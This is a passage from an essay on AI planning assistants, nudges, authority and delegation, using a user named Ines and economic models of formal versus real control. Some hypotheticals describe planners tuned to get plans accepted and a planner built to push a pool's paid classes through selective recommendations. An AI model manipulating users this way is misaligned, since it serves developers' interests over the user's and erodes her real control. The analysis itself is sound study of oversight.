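On that reading, the fixed app fails the test alone but passes it together with its designer, who would have shipped another layout if the trial had gone another way. The test also distinguishes the two wide buttons. If the wide button had made people press "accept" less often, the designer who chose it for neatness would still have used it, but the software would not have kept it. The two buttons look the same on the screen, but the designer's reasons or the program's records would show which is which.

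If designers count as part of the system, though, the calendar and its makers together also adapt to its effect on users, because the makers would presumably redraw it if its layout made people miss their appointments. The same may be true of every competently made product. Anyone applying the test must therefore also ask which effect the system is tuned to.

Kenton and colleagues also have a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. The tester cuts the link between that thing and its consequences, lets the agent learn about the cut, and sees whether it still adapts. The mouse adjusts to how slippery the ice is only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese, so it would have no reason to adjust if that link were cut. For the tuned plan, the test would be to stop pressing "accept" from affecting how Ines spends her day. If the software still favoured the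 layout she accepts most often, it would be tuned to acceptance itself. The calendar's makers, by contrast, care whether she can find her appointments, and they would have no reason to redraw it because she found the eleven o'clock call and decided to skip it.

The same method distinguishes a plan tuned to acceptance from one tuned to the user's stated goal. Suppose Ines tells her planner in January that she wants to swim more often, and the software keeps whichever layout gets her to the pool most often. When the plan opens with the swim, she accepts it on 70 per cent of mornings but swims on only 30 per cent of those days, perhaps because accepting the plan already feels like an achievement. When it opens with the translation, she accepts it on 55 per cent of mornings and swims on 40 per cent of those days. Software tuned to acceptance would therefore show her the swim first, while software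 tuned to her stated goal would show her the translation first. If one layout did better on both measures, the two planners would look identical.

The planner tuned to Ines's goal passes the adaptation test as clearly as the other one does, because it would switch to swim-first mornings if they began to get her into the water. So it is a choice architect and it steers her, even though she asked for the result. That seems correct, since someone who asks a friend not to let her skip the gym is also asking for pressure. The test identifies steering, but whether a choice Ines makes under steering she requested is still her own depends on the separate conditions of autonomy.

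Ines could run a rough version of the test herself. For a month she could dismiss every plan that opens with the swim and accept every plan that opens with the tax return. If the tax return starts to appear first more often, the software is adapting to her. If nothing changes, she has learnt less, since the layout may have come from a trial on other people that ended before she installed the app. The developers could find out more easily by running the program on invented records.

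### Choice engines and the freedom to refuse

An architect with the right target might be what people need. In the published version of *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argues for AI-powered "choice engines" to help people who lack information or make predictable mistakes. The 2024 draft defines a choice engine as an instrument that takes some information from people about themselves and their preferences, then recommends what they ought to choose. For example, someone might get a short list of laptops after asking for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and has an eight-hour battery life.

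The case is stronger where people's judgement tends to fail. Many buyers give too much weight to immediate costs, and may turn down a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but would save them $8,000 in fuel over ten years. A choice engine could label the options "Good", "Better" and "Best", or display a single car as "Best For You" and show the others on request. Unlike a printed label, it could treat people differently and leave alone those who don't need help. Sunstein (2026) presents the idea in *Liberal AI* as a liberal one, because personalisation respects differences in what people care about, and the user can always choose otherwise. He also warns that self-interested companies could use such engines to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards.

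These engines differ on the adaptation test. One that matches laptops to a list of requirements doesn't adapt to the buyer's reactions, so it is closer to Ines's ranked list. One that corrects biases may well have to adapt, because it succeeds only if its display changes what people choose. In the 2024 draft, a moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of poor options, such as extra clicks or a prompt asking whether the user is sure. These obstacles are "light patterns", in contrast to the "dark patterns" that companies use to harm their customers. The tuned plan's hidden "edit" button could be either, because the same obstacle counts as light or dark depending on whether it makes the user's life better.

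Somebody has to decide what "better" means. Koralus asks who would buy an assistant that showed its owner gruesome warnings she disliked, and concludes that many personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the system. Sunstein partly concedes this with the phrase "authorized or required by law". Koralus's argument applies less well to Ines and the pool, because people do pay for things that annoy them into exercising.

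Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, raises a different difficulty that arises even if the engine is honest and works well. The full menu remains available, but the engine is right so often that overriding it "starts to feel like pride". Suppose that on each of a hundred mornings there are two possible days, one better than the other. The engine identifies the better one 90 times, Ines would identify it 70 times without help, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 mornings, and the engine will be right on 27 of those and Ines on seven. If all she knows is that they disagree, she does best by always deferring to the engine. If lack of practice then makes her worse at planning, so that she would be right only 60 times, they will disagree on 42 mornings and she will be right on six of them. Cosmos Institute calls this a ratchet, because each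 deferral makes the next one more reasonable.

Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, answers the charge that this takes something away from Ines by arguing that people who are nudged fully retain their agency, because they remain free to choose otherwise. The Verfassungsblog piece adds that some nudges promote autonomy by leaving people more time for what concerns them, and Ines may be glad to stop thinking about the order of her errands. The calculation also assumes that she can't tell the seven mornings from the rest, but sometimes she can. If she knows that the neighbour who suggested coffee has just lost his job, and the engine doesn't have that information, she has a good reason to refuse the plan that leaves him out.

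The freedom to refuse is useful to Ines as long as she sometimes knows things the engine doesn't and still checks for them. We can learn little about the engine from how often she refuses, because she would rarely refuse either an engine that was nearly always right or one that had simply learnt which layout she accepts.

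## Advice, authority and delegation

Even a complete record of the plans Ines accepts wouldn't show whether she checks each one against what she knows about the day or stopped checking in January. Philosophers of law have long tried to explain a similar difference, between following an order and taking good advice.

### Adding a reason and replacing reasons

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished counsel, which is justified by its benefit to the hearer, from command, which the speaker expects the hearer to follow simply because he wants it done. H. L. A. Hart (1997) builds on this distinction in *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish version of an essay from 1982. A commander wants the hearer to be guided by his will instead of thinking through the merits herself. Even treating his will as the strongest reason would require her to weigh it against others,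 which he wants her not to do. Hart calls a reason of this kind "peremptory", a term from Roman law for procedural steps that ended argument.

Commanders often add threats, but Hart regards these as a fallback for when the hearer doesn't accept the command as peremptory. A threat gives her a strong reason to include in her deliberation. A driver who slows down because she decides the time saved isn't worth the fine has complied with the speed limit, but has weighed the limit like any other consideration.

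Commands also give reasons that are "content-independent". A sergeant can order a recruit to march, stand still or peel potatoes, and in each case he means the order itself to be a reason to do it. Ordinary reasons depend on what the act would achieve, so feeling cold is a reason to close the window but not to ring the dentist. Promises resemble commands in both respects, since someone who has promised to help a friend move house isn't supposed to reconsider on the day whether helping is worthwhile.

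Joseph Raz made a similar idea central to his theory of authority. He says that an authority's directives give people "pre-emptive" reasons, which replace some of the reasons they would otherwise weigh. His standard example is an arbitrator, whose decision is supposed to reflect the reasons that two people in a dispute bring to him. If they then weigh his decision alongside those same reasons, they count the reasons twice.

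The same can happen with a planner. Suppose Ines can either translate or have coffee with her neighbour at two o'clock. She gives the Thursday deadline a weight of 4 and the coffee a weight of 5, so without the planner she would have coffee. The planner's single plan schedules translation at two because of the deadline. If she adds the plan as a separate reason with a weight of 3, translation outweighs coffee by 7 to 5, although she has learnt nothing new about her day.

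She can avoid this in two ways. She can treat the plan as advice and change the weights only if she learns something from it. If she learns that the translation will take seven hours rather than five, for example, the deadline should count for more than 4. Or she can treat the plan as pre-emptive, set aside both the 4 and the 5, and translate. On Raz's account, though, a directive replaces only the reasons that the authority was supposed to take into account, so even if she defers to the plan, she may still consider the neighbour's lost job, which the software has no information about.

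### Two users of the single plan

Pavel is also a freelance translator and uses the single plan too. On this Tuesday he has the same commitments as Ines and receives the same schedule. Both carry it out to the minute.

Ines read the plan and considered swimming at lunchtime, but she remembered that the pool is crowded then and left the plan alone. Pavel read the first line and started translating. If asked at noon why he is going to do his tax return at three, he would say that it is on the plan, and he would say the same about the swim. Ines would mention the tax deadline at the end of the month. For Pavel, the plan is a content-independent reason.

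The software's records would show an accepted plan and a completed day for both Ines and Pavel. But if a bad plan had put the tax return first and left the translation for Wednesday night, Ines would have changed it, while Pavel would have followed it and worked late. Hart notes that people may conform to commands simply because they were already disposed to do what was commanded, so conformity alone doesn't show that they recognise any authority. An observer would also have to know what they would do if the commands were different.

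Pavel defers to his planner, in that he accepts its verdict instead of weighing the options himself. Obeying it would require more. According to Owens, in *What is the problem with authority*, a person obeys a command when she complies simply because she recognises that its source obliges her to, and not because of the command's other merits. Pavel doesn't feel obliged to do anything. If he skipped the tax return, he might be annoyed with himself, but he wouldn't think he had wronged the planner.

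### When deference is justified

Whether someone treats a planner as an authority is a different question from whether they have good reason to. For the second question, Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, sets two conditions on legitimate authority, each applied to one person and one kind of matter at a time:

1. The normal justification thesis. She would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway, meaning reasons other than the authority's directives, if she intends to let those directives guide her than if she doesn't.
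2. The independence condition. The matter is one where conforming to reason is better than deciding for herself without the authority's help.

The first condition compares two ways of deciding. In the earlier example, the choice engine was right on 90 mornings out of 100 and Ines alone on 70. If she overrules it on half of the mornings when they disagree, but can't tell which half to choose, she is right on only about 80. This supports treating the engine's output as pre-emptive, not merely as a heavy reason.

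But Ines need not follow the engine blindly. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. Someone adding thirty numbers may be off by thousands, and nobody will notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers isn't whole and the total is, anyone can see the error at a glance, even if it is tiny. A swim planned for an hour when the pool is shut is a clear mistake. If three of the engine's ten errors are like that and Ines corrects them, she gets 93 mornings right and still doesn't have to plan the other days herself. Pavel could do the same and still defer. Underestimating how much a friendship matters could be a far greater mistake, but Ines would find it only by weighing up the day's options herself.

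The independence condition limits deference even where the engine is more accurate. People often want to choose their own friends, or how to spend a free afternoon, even if someone else might choose better. A planner could therefore meet both conditions when preparing a tax return but fail the independence condition when arranging coffee with a neighbour. Its makers cannot tell which matters meet that condition by measuring the planner's accuracy.

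Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, holds that authority is inseparable from accountability and objects that the normal justification thesis offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose Pavel would eat better if he did everything his sister, a dietitian, told him. That gives him a reason to follow her instructions, but it doesn't give her the standing to demand that he follow them or to call him to account if he has cake.

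The objection weakens Raz's account of governments and employers, because improving a citizen is a strange basis for a right to rule her. It matters little when Raz's conditions are applied to planners, which need no right to rule anyone. There, the conditions show when a person has good reason to defer to a tool, and Darwall's point explains why she breaks no duty to it if she stops.

### Who settles the day

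The single plan is finished by half past seven, but it still affects what its users do at two. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains how. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their later selves, so they decide some things in advance. Once Ines intends to translate from one to three, she treats the matter as settled. She plans around it, perhaps by eating lunch early, and stops considering options that conflict with it, such as coffee at two.

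Once Ines has formed an intention of this kind, she also tends not to reconsider it. If she reopened the question whenever a message arrived, she would get little translating done, and no client could rely on her. She should still reconsider if a pipe bursts in the kitchen. Bratman judges whether a person is reasonable in keeping to a plan largely by whether her general habits of reconsidering serve her well over time.

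At two o'clock, Ines isn't weighing translation against coffee either, and she wouldn't be if she had written the schedule herself on Monday night. Someone who has stopped weighing the reasons for each act may not be taking direction, because keeping to one's own decisions also requires this. Pavel differs from someone with a handwritten plan in that he didn't do the weighing earlier.

A user who adopts a generated plan still settles her own day, even if the software wrote every line, much as a diner who accepts the waiter's suggestion still orders her own dinner. The schedule on Ines's screen at seven becomes a plan in Bratman's sense only when she adopts it, because until then nobody intends to carry it out.

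Pavel's case is less simple. Bratman observes that plans are usually partial, so people settle on an end first and leave the details for later. He also observes that some intentions are general policies, such as always wearing a seat belt. If Pavel decided in January to do whatever his planner listed on working days, he settled one general question and left the software to decide each day's details. If he never made such a decision and only got used to starting on the first line, it is hard to find a point at which he settled anything beyond the next task.

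The booking agent can change the facts of a person's day without anyone intending the change. Ines wakes at eight to find that the agent has booked a dentist appointment, which she had formed no intention to keep. She still has to decide whether to go, but she now has more reason to, because somebody expects her.

### What a user can hand over

Pavel's decision in January, if he made one, was a delegation he could revoke. People also delegate tasks that involve little or no deciding, and the word "delegation" covers large differences in what they hand over. The dental check-up shows three of these differences.

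| What Ines hands over | What she has decided | What remains for the agent to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | To see her usual dentist on Thursday at ten | Nothing except how to place the booking |
| Choice of means | To have a check-up this month | Which dentist, on which day |
| Choice of ends | That she wants a good month | Whether the check-up matters more than the swim or the translation |

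Delegation and deference can occur separately. When Ines delegates only the execution, she has weighed the reasons herself and defers to nobody about what to do. Someone who gradually comes to follow a planner without deciding to is deferring but hasn't delegated anything, since delegating requires a decision to hand something over.

The booking agent combines all three kinds of delegation. It chooses what goes into the day, picks the appointment and books it. If its user turned it on to avoid phone calls, she may have meant to delegate only execution but also let it rank her ends. She could take both back by turning the agent off, but that would not cancel the bookings it had already made.

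Means are difficult to separate from ends in practice. An agent finding Ines a dentist this month must decide whether a cheaper appointment is worth a longer journey, or whether an early one justifies losing an hour of translation. Each choice ranks her ends, and she can state that ranking beforehand only if she already has one. Abdollahpouri and colleagues distinguish explicit preferences, such as a nonstop flight that arrives before six, from preferences that people construct while they look at options or reflect, such as a dress that feels right for a friend's wedding. If Ines finds out what she wants by looking through the options, an agent that looks for her also takes over part of deciding what she wants.

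That explains why the same paper gives choosing something to watch tonight a low rating for delegation, although almost nothing depends on it. For many decisions between the extremes, the authors recommend that an agent draw up a shortlist and a person make the final choice. They are less consistent about health insurance for a family, which they rate medium to high for delegation. They also rate its stakes high, and their own rule is that high stakes call for human oversight even when people can state their preferences fairly well. A shortlist also leaves part of the choice to the agent, because the user will not consider an insurance plan that the agent has removed.

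People seem to treat consulting an AI adviser differently from delegating to one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) found that participants opted for no AI adviser in 12 per cent of choices when they would be consulting it, and in 38 per cent when it would act for them.

A public argument in November 2026 concerned the same distinctions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should hand some authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He distinguished an AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or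 designing a cancer drug, from one that governs society (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei's distinction roughly separates execution and the choice of means from the choice of ends. It works well for a taxi, whose passenger names the destination. According to Mills, Amodei has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. The distinction works less well there, because a system that allocates scarce hospital beds has to rank some patients' needs above others'. Mills also cites him as expecting that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. This is Raz's independence condition in different words, so in those cases AI's better record of decisions would not be enough to justify a handover.

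### Deference as a test of direction

Pavel and Ines suggest that a user starts taking direction from a tool once she treats its output as pre-emptive. Before that, the tool only advises her. This proposal fits the two Tuesdays, but it has some awkward consequences.

People treat the output of many tools as pre-emptive without seeming to take direction from them. Ines doesn't check the railway timetable against her own sense of when trains tend to leave, and when a thermometer reads 38.6 degrees, she trusts it over her hand on her forehead. Both tools replace her judgement about a fact, but she still weighs for herself whether to travel or cancel her call. If she defers to a planner about doing her tax return at three, it replaces her judgement about what to do. The test should therefore count only deference about what to do.

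That amendment leaves difficult cases, because a fact can decide an action. If Ines always stays at home when her temperature is above 38 degrees, the thermometer reading determines what she does, but she supplied the rule and the thermometer only showed that it applied. A planner may also present a choice as a fact. The line "no time for coffee today" is true only if the translation takes priority, though it looks like a report about the calendar. Someone who accepts it as they would a train time has, without noticing, deferred to the planner about what to do.

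It is also doubtful whether planners issue directives at all. Hart compares commands with two other ways of using words to get someone to act: shouting "Boo" to make someone jump, and telling a man that his house is on fire so that he runs home. The shout works without the hearer recognising any intention, and the news works because he believes it. A command is meant to work because the hearer recognises that the speaker intends him to act, and takes that as a reason to do so. The calendar and the ranked list are like the news of the fire. The tuned plan's early arrival and wide button are closer to the shout, because they can affect Ines whether or not she recognises a purpose behind them. Only the single plan looks much like an instruction, and even then she doesn't have to think that anyone wants her to swim at six.

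Direction doesn't require a command, because a person can defer without one. Pavel would reason the same way if his schedule contained no imperatives. But a couple who toss a coin to choose a film also treat the result as settling the matter, and it would be odd to say that the coin directs them. They use it because they have decided that either film will do, and the result doesn't depend on the merits of either. Pavel's single plan, by contrast, depends on deadlines and durations, and he follows it because he expects it to reflect what he has reason to do. The test therefore needs a second amendment. The user must take the output as a verdict on what she should do, and something other than her own weighing must have produced that verdict.

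Someone may accept both amendments and still object that a person can choose to defer for good reasons. Robert Paul Wolff denied in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that deferring leaves her fully self-governing. He held that an autonomous person may do what another tells him, but not because the other has told him. Ines is autonomous on Tuesday by that standard, and Pavel is not.

Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) rejects this standard. He understands autonomy as a person's capacity to reflect critically on her own desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of her values. She may use this capacity as she chooses, including to decide that someone else should guide her. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When the sailors later ignore his orders to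 untie him, they limit his freedom of movement but help him live as he has decided to. Dworkin adds that if autonomy required independence in every choice, an autonomous person could not be loyal or committed to anything, since loyalty and commitment involve letting other people's wishes and one's own past promises determine what one does.

Dworkin seems right about Odysseus, who chose a particular restraint for one stretch of sea and for a reason he could state. His argument is harder to accept when someone hands over every decision. Dworkin allows that a person who decides to do whatever his mother or priest tells him may count as autonomous, but critics may reply that such a person governed himself once and then stopped. Dworkin has a reasonable answer if the person can still reconsider and would do so when given cause. If the person has lost that ability, his past decision explains his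 situation but doesn't make each new act his own.

Pavel's policy could be like Odysseus's. In January, after missing two deadlines and noticing that he did the easy jobs first, he resolved to follow the planner on working days until the tax return was done. On a Tuesday in March, he looks just like someone who has drifted into following it, but he would respond differently to changes in its record. If the planner caused three missed deadlines in a row, a person with a considered policy would drop it or restrict it to smaller jobs, because he adopted the policy expecting to miss fewer, whereas a person who had merely got used to the planner might go on as before.

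So a considered policy of deference is not a counterexample to the test. Pavel takes direction from his planner and still governs himself, as a patient may when she follows a treatment she has chosen. The objection refutes only the further assumption that taking direction is always a loss.

The other planners pose a more serious problem for the test. Ines may weigh the tuned plan line by line every morning and treat nothing in it as pre-emptive. Under the test, the plan then counts as advice, even though the software chose what she reads first for its effect on how she weighs the plan. And when she oversleeps, the booking agent spends her money even though she has not treated any output as a reason.

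## The right to refuse and real control: two models

In both cases Ines keeps the right to refuse. She can edit or dismiss the tuned plan, and she can stop the booking agent if she wakes in time. A developer could point to that right as proof that she is in charge, and supporters of choice engines rely on it too. Two economic models show why the right to refuse is weaker evidence of control than it seems. Both assume a user who reasons perfectly, so their results don't depend on her being lazy or inattentive.

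### Knowing enough to overrule

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, a chief executive has the right to overrule a division manager. But an executive who knows little about the manager's project will approve it for fear of picking something worse, so the manager has real authority even though the executive keeps formal authority.

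Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects to propose. Let Ines be the principal and the single plan the agent, so that the projects are ways of spending a day. Her best day is worth 1 to her. One other day is worth 0, the same as having no plan. The rest would leave her worse off, so she never picks a day blindly. The model needs four more quantities:

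- *E* is the probability that Ines finds out for herself which day is best. She sets it by deciding how much to check.
- *e* is the probability that the planner finds a day to propose.
- *a* is the probability that the day its developers would like her to have is also her best one. If it isn't, it is the day worth 0.
- *E*²/2 is the cost of checking, which makes each further bit of certainty dearer than the last.

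If Ines has found her best day, she chooses it whatever the planner proposes. If she hasn't, and there is a proposal, she accepts it, because it may be her best day and can't be worse than no plan. The planner therefore determines her day with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, which is its real control. Her expected payoff is

*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea* − *E*²/2.

A little more checking replaces an outcome worth *ae* on average with one worth 1, so the marginal gain from raising *E* is 1 − *ae*, and the marginal cost is *E*. She does best where the two are equal, at *E* = 1 − *ae*. Aghion and Tirole state the condition for checking costs in general, and the squared cost is a convenient special case.

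Now let *a* be 0.9, and compare a planner that finds a day half the time with an improved one that always does.

| On an average morning | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ines finds her best day herself | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the planner determines her day | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| Chance that she accepts a day that isn't her best | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| Chance that she overrules a proposal | 0.0275 | 0.01 |
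| Her payoff, after the cost of checking | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The improvement quadruples the planner's real control and makes Ines about 50 per cent better off. She now accepts a second-best day on nine mornings in a hundred instead of two. In return, she puts much less effort into checking and no longer has the twenty or so mornings when nobody found a day. Nobody has tricked her, and she would choose the improved planner again.

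Her right to refuse, though, now rarely affects the outcome. Aghion and Tirole point out that it makes a difference only when both sides are informed. Her choice and the planner's must also differ, so the probability is *Ee*(1 − *a*), or one morning in a hundred with the improved planner. If the developers deleted the "edit" and "dismiss" buttons and Ines went on checking as before, the other 99 mornings would turn out the same. Her follow rate, the share of recommendations she acts on, also reveals little. It rises only from 94.5 per cent with the weaker planner to 99 per cent with the improved one, even though control of most of her days passes from her to the software.

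Others have drawn the same lesson for AI at work. *Behavioural feasible set*, a 2026 paper on AI decision support, observes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers formally sign off on decisions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, treats human approval as meaningful only when the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation.

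The right to refuse has one use even for someone who knows nothing, which Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote. Suppose the planner might propose a day that would harm Ines, perhaps by leaving too little time for the translation. She can refuse every plan until she sees proof that it leaves five hours for that work before Thursday. This works only if she can verify the proof, and she will still approve whatever passes, but it gives her some control over the worst outcomes without planning the day herself.

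### What makes people check

The rule *E* = 1 − *ae* predicts that people check a tool less as it improves, though they would check more if the benefit at stake were larger. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, described roughly this behaviour, adjusting their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. Some had decided to check less, which fits the model. Others noticed only afterwards that they had been checking less, as one did when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The model doesn't account for checking that lapses unnoticed.

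Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Those given an AI that was 85 per cent accurate spent less time on each application than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate. They also judged the candidates less well on a scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account, though the difference was less clear when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions.

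Better advice can lead to worse decisions for Ines too. With a planner that finds a day only a fifth of the time, she would check until *E* was 0.82 and get her best day on 85 mornings in a hundred. If *e* rises to 0.5, she gets it on only 75. Her payoff still rises, from 0.52 to 0.60, because she saves more in effort than she loses in worse days. The recruiters' employer would suffer from the mistakes without benefiting from the saved effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to this situation and find that an employer may prefer a less reliable AI, or even a biased one, so that people keep working at the decision.

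The formula fits less well at the other extreme, where the user has no adviser. It implies that she checks until she is certain, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worst on average when they had no AI. It may also exaggerate how readily people give up control. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), accurate AI predictions reduced participants' effort but hardly affected the precision of their own judgements. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) found that people often kept the right to decide when they would have earned more by handing it over, and that those in control put in too much effort.

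How much Ines checks also depends on what she believes about the developers' interests. Suppose she thinks *a* is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. She will still set *E* at 0.10, and the improved planner will still determine her day on 90 mornings out of 100, but 45 of those days will be second-best. Her payoff falls to about 0.55, less than she had with the weaker planner. On the ten or so mornings when she discovers her best day herself, she will disagree with the plan about five times, where she expected to disagree once. She can therefore learn something about the developers, as well as about the day, from a few thorough checks.

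The developers could make those checks easier by showing why the software chose each item. Whether they would gain from this depends on how good the planner is. Aghion and Tirole show that an adviser whom the user can overrule benefits from her being better informed only if the chance that her own choice suits the adviser is higher than the chance that the adviser finds its favourite option. If Ines's best day suits the developers with probability 0.9, they gain from explaining the plan when *e* is 0.5 and lose when *e* is 1. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) raises a similar concern that strategic AI systems' incentive to share information may depend on what they think the human already knows.

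### Deadlines and cancellation fees

Time pressure has much the same effect as making a proposal harder to check. In a version of the model where the user investigates only after receiving a proposal, Aghion and Tirole find that she investigates less the sooner the opportunity will expire. If her interests are close enough to the adviser's, she approves without investigating. They also suggest, without a formal analysis, that an adviser with a self-serving proposal might delay it to avoid being overruled, although a late proposal could arouse suspicion. If the booking agent showed Ines its plan at 7.25 and acted at 7.30, she could still press the stop button, but she would have much less chance to find out whether she should.

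Once the agent has acted, Ines is in the position that Aghion and Tirole call "contingent delegation". The agent needs no prior approval, and the principal can reverse what it did, but only at a cost. Suppose cancelling the swim and arranging something else would cost Ines €10 in fees and trouble. If she realises at eight that she would have preferred a different plan for the day, she will keep the booking if that plan is worth €4 more to her, but cancel if it is worth €40 more. In the €4 case, she has the right to refuse and knows what she would rather do, but she still spends the day as the agent arranged it. Whoever sets the cancellation fee therefore also decides how large a mistake must be before she corrects it.

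### A recommendation that is always followed

In Aghion and Tirole's model, Ines could find her own best day if she worked at it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, consider someone who depends on another party for information. Their example is a judge who knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor, who wants convictions, decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must report the full result. By choosing the right investigation, he can get her to convict 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows exactly what he is doing and knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent.

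A planner could do the same with a paid evening class at Ines's pool. The class suits her on 30 days out of 100, but she can't tell which. She goes if the chance that it suits her is at least 50 per cent, so without a planner she never goes, which is the right choice on 70 days. Suppose the planner can identify the suitable days, and the pool pays its developers for every class she attends. They build it to recommend the class on all 30 suitable days and on 30 of the 70 others. A recommended class then has a 30/60, or 50 per cent, chance of suiting her, so she goes. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a user who is exactly indifferent does what the adviser prefers. Without that assumption, the planner would have to recommend the class on one fewer unsuitable day.) When the planner doesn't recommend the class, she can be sure that it wouldn't suit her.

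| Planner | Days it recommends the class | Recommendations she follows | Days she chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70 |
| Built to fill classes | 60 | All | 70 |
| Honest | 30 | All | 100 |

The planner built to fill classes takes her from no classes to 60, but she makes the right choice exactly as often as before. She gains 30 good evenings and 30 bad ones. The honest planner also has a perfect follow rate, and with it she makes the right choice every time. So a perfect follow rate doesn't show that a planner is steering the user or that it is serving her well.

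The two follow rates match because of a general result. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any way of informing a user can be replaced by plain recommendations that she always follows, without changing what she does in any situation. They prove this by relabeling each message with the action it would have led to. Economists call this property "obedience", as *Information Bargaining* (2025) explains, but it means only that the user has no reason to depart from the recommendation, given what she learns from it.

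Comparing Ines's behaviour with and without the planner doesn't separate the two designs either. The difference, called the counterfactual effect, is 60 evenings for the first design and 30 for the second, but an honest planner could also have a large effect on someone if the class often suited them. The outcomes of the evenings do separate the designs, because a recommended class suits Ines half the time under the first and always under the second. A log of accepted recommendations doesn't contain those outcomes.

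The planner's recommendations on 60 days are persuasive because it leaves the class out on the other 40, so she might be mistaken to see those omissions as a sign that it is trustworthy. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who becomes more credible to some customers by frankly telling others that a car isn't for them.

The more demanding the user, the fewer bad options a planner can recommend and still be followed. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) gives a formula for a buyer deciding whether to pay a price *c* for something worth *v* if it is good. If good units occur with probability *p*, a seller can recommend at most a share *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*v*/*c* − 1) of the bad ones before the buyer stops following its recommendations. With *p* at 0.3 and *v* at twice *c*, that share is 3/7, or 30 of the 70 bad days in every 100. If Ines went only when the chance of a good day was at least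 75 per cent, the share would fall to 1/7, or ten bad days.

### What a little knowledge of her own does

Suppose Ines also notices how tired she is by five o'clock, and from this she can judge whether the class would suit her, with 60 per cent accuracy. That alone isn't enough to get her to a class, but it makes a considerable difference when combined with the recommendations. If the planner still recommends a class on 60 days, she will go only when her own judgement agrees, so she attends 30 classes and chooses correctly on 76 days.

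Developers who knew this would do better to drop ten of the bad recommendations. The class would then suit her on 30 of the 50 recommended days. She would feel too tired on 12 of the suitable days and 12 of the unsuitable ones, so even when tired she would have a 50 per cent chance of the class suiting her. She would follow every recommendation and be right on 80 days. Her knowledge would have improved the advice without her refusing any of it, so a user who never refuses may still have some real control.

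Refusing recommendations at random does much less to reduce harm. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which a platform and its sellers exploit the weaknesses of AI shopping agents. When shoppers ignored the AI's recommendation 10 to 20 per cent of the time and chose the best product themselves, the harm fell by only 9 to 20 per cent. A good part of it remained even when they did so half the time. But these shoppers overrode good and bad recommendations equally often, so people who checked the suspicious ones first could expect to do better.

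### Lies, layouts and changing tastes

Kamenica and Gentzkow's user is never worse off with an adviser than without one, because she knows how the recommendations are made and could ignore them. They also assume that the adviser can't misreport a result once the method is fixed. That is reasonable for a registered drug trial or a prosecutor legally required to disclose evidence. It is less reasonable for an app like Ines's planner, whose rule she has never seen and whose developers can change it overnight. If she wrongly believed the planner's recommendations were honest, it could recommend the class on all 100 days, and she would go every time even though going was the right choice on only 30.

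She would presumably notice after a few weeks of bad evenings. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* treats credibility as a stock that lies use up, and tests this in buying games. Sellers who recommended everything sold almost a third more than honest sellers where the paper's formula allowed it, but less where it didn't. In three later comparisons just inside the permitted range, recommending everything also lost sales, which suggests that buyers may lose patience sooner than the formula predicts.

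The tuned plan falls largely outside this model. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and distinguishes it from changing people's incentives or making an action easier. Putting the swim at the top of the screen gives Ines no new information about it, and a perfectly rational user would plan the same day whatever the order. If the order changes what she does, it does so through limits on attention that Kamenica and Gentzkow assume don't exist, so their guarantee that she ends up no worse off doesn't apply.

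Both models also take her preferences as given. Suppose Ines attends the 60 classes and comes to enjoy them all, including those on the 30 days that didn't suit her before. The next year the planner recommends the same 60 days by the same rule. It is right every time by her new preferences and counts as an honest planner, but by her old ones it is still wrong on half the evenings it recommends. Neither model provides a way to decide which preferences should count.

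## Autonomy: when a followed recommendation is still one's own choice

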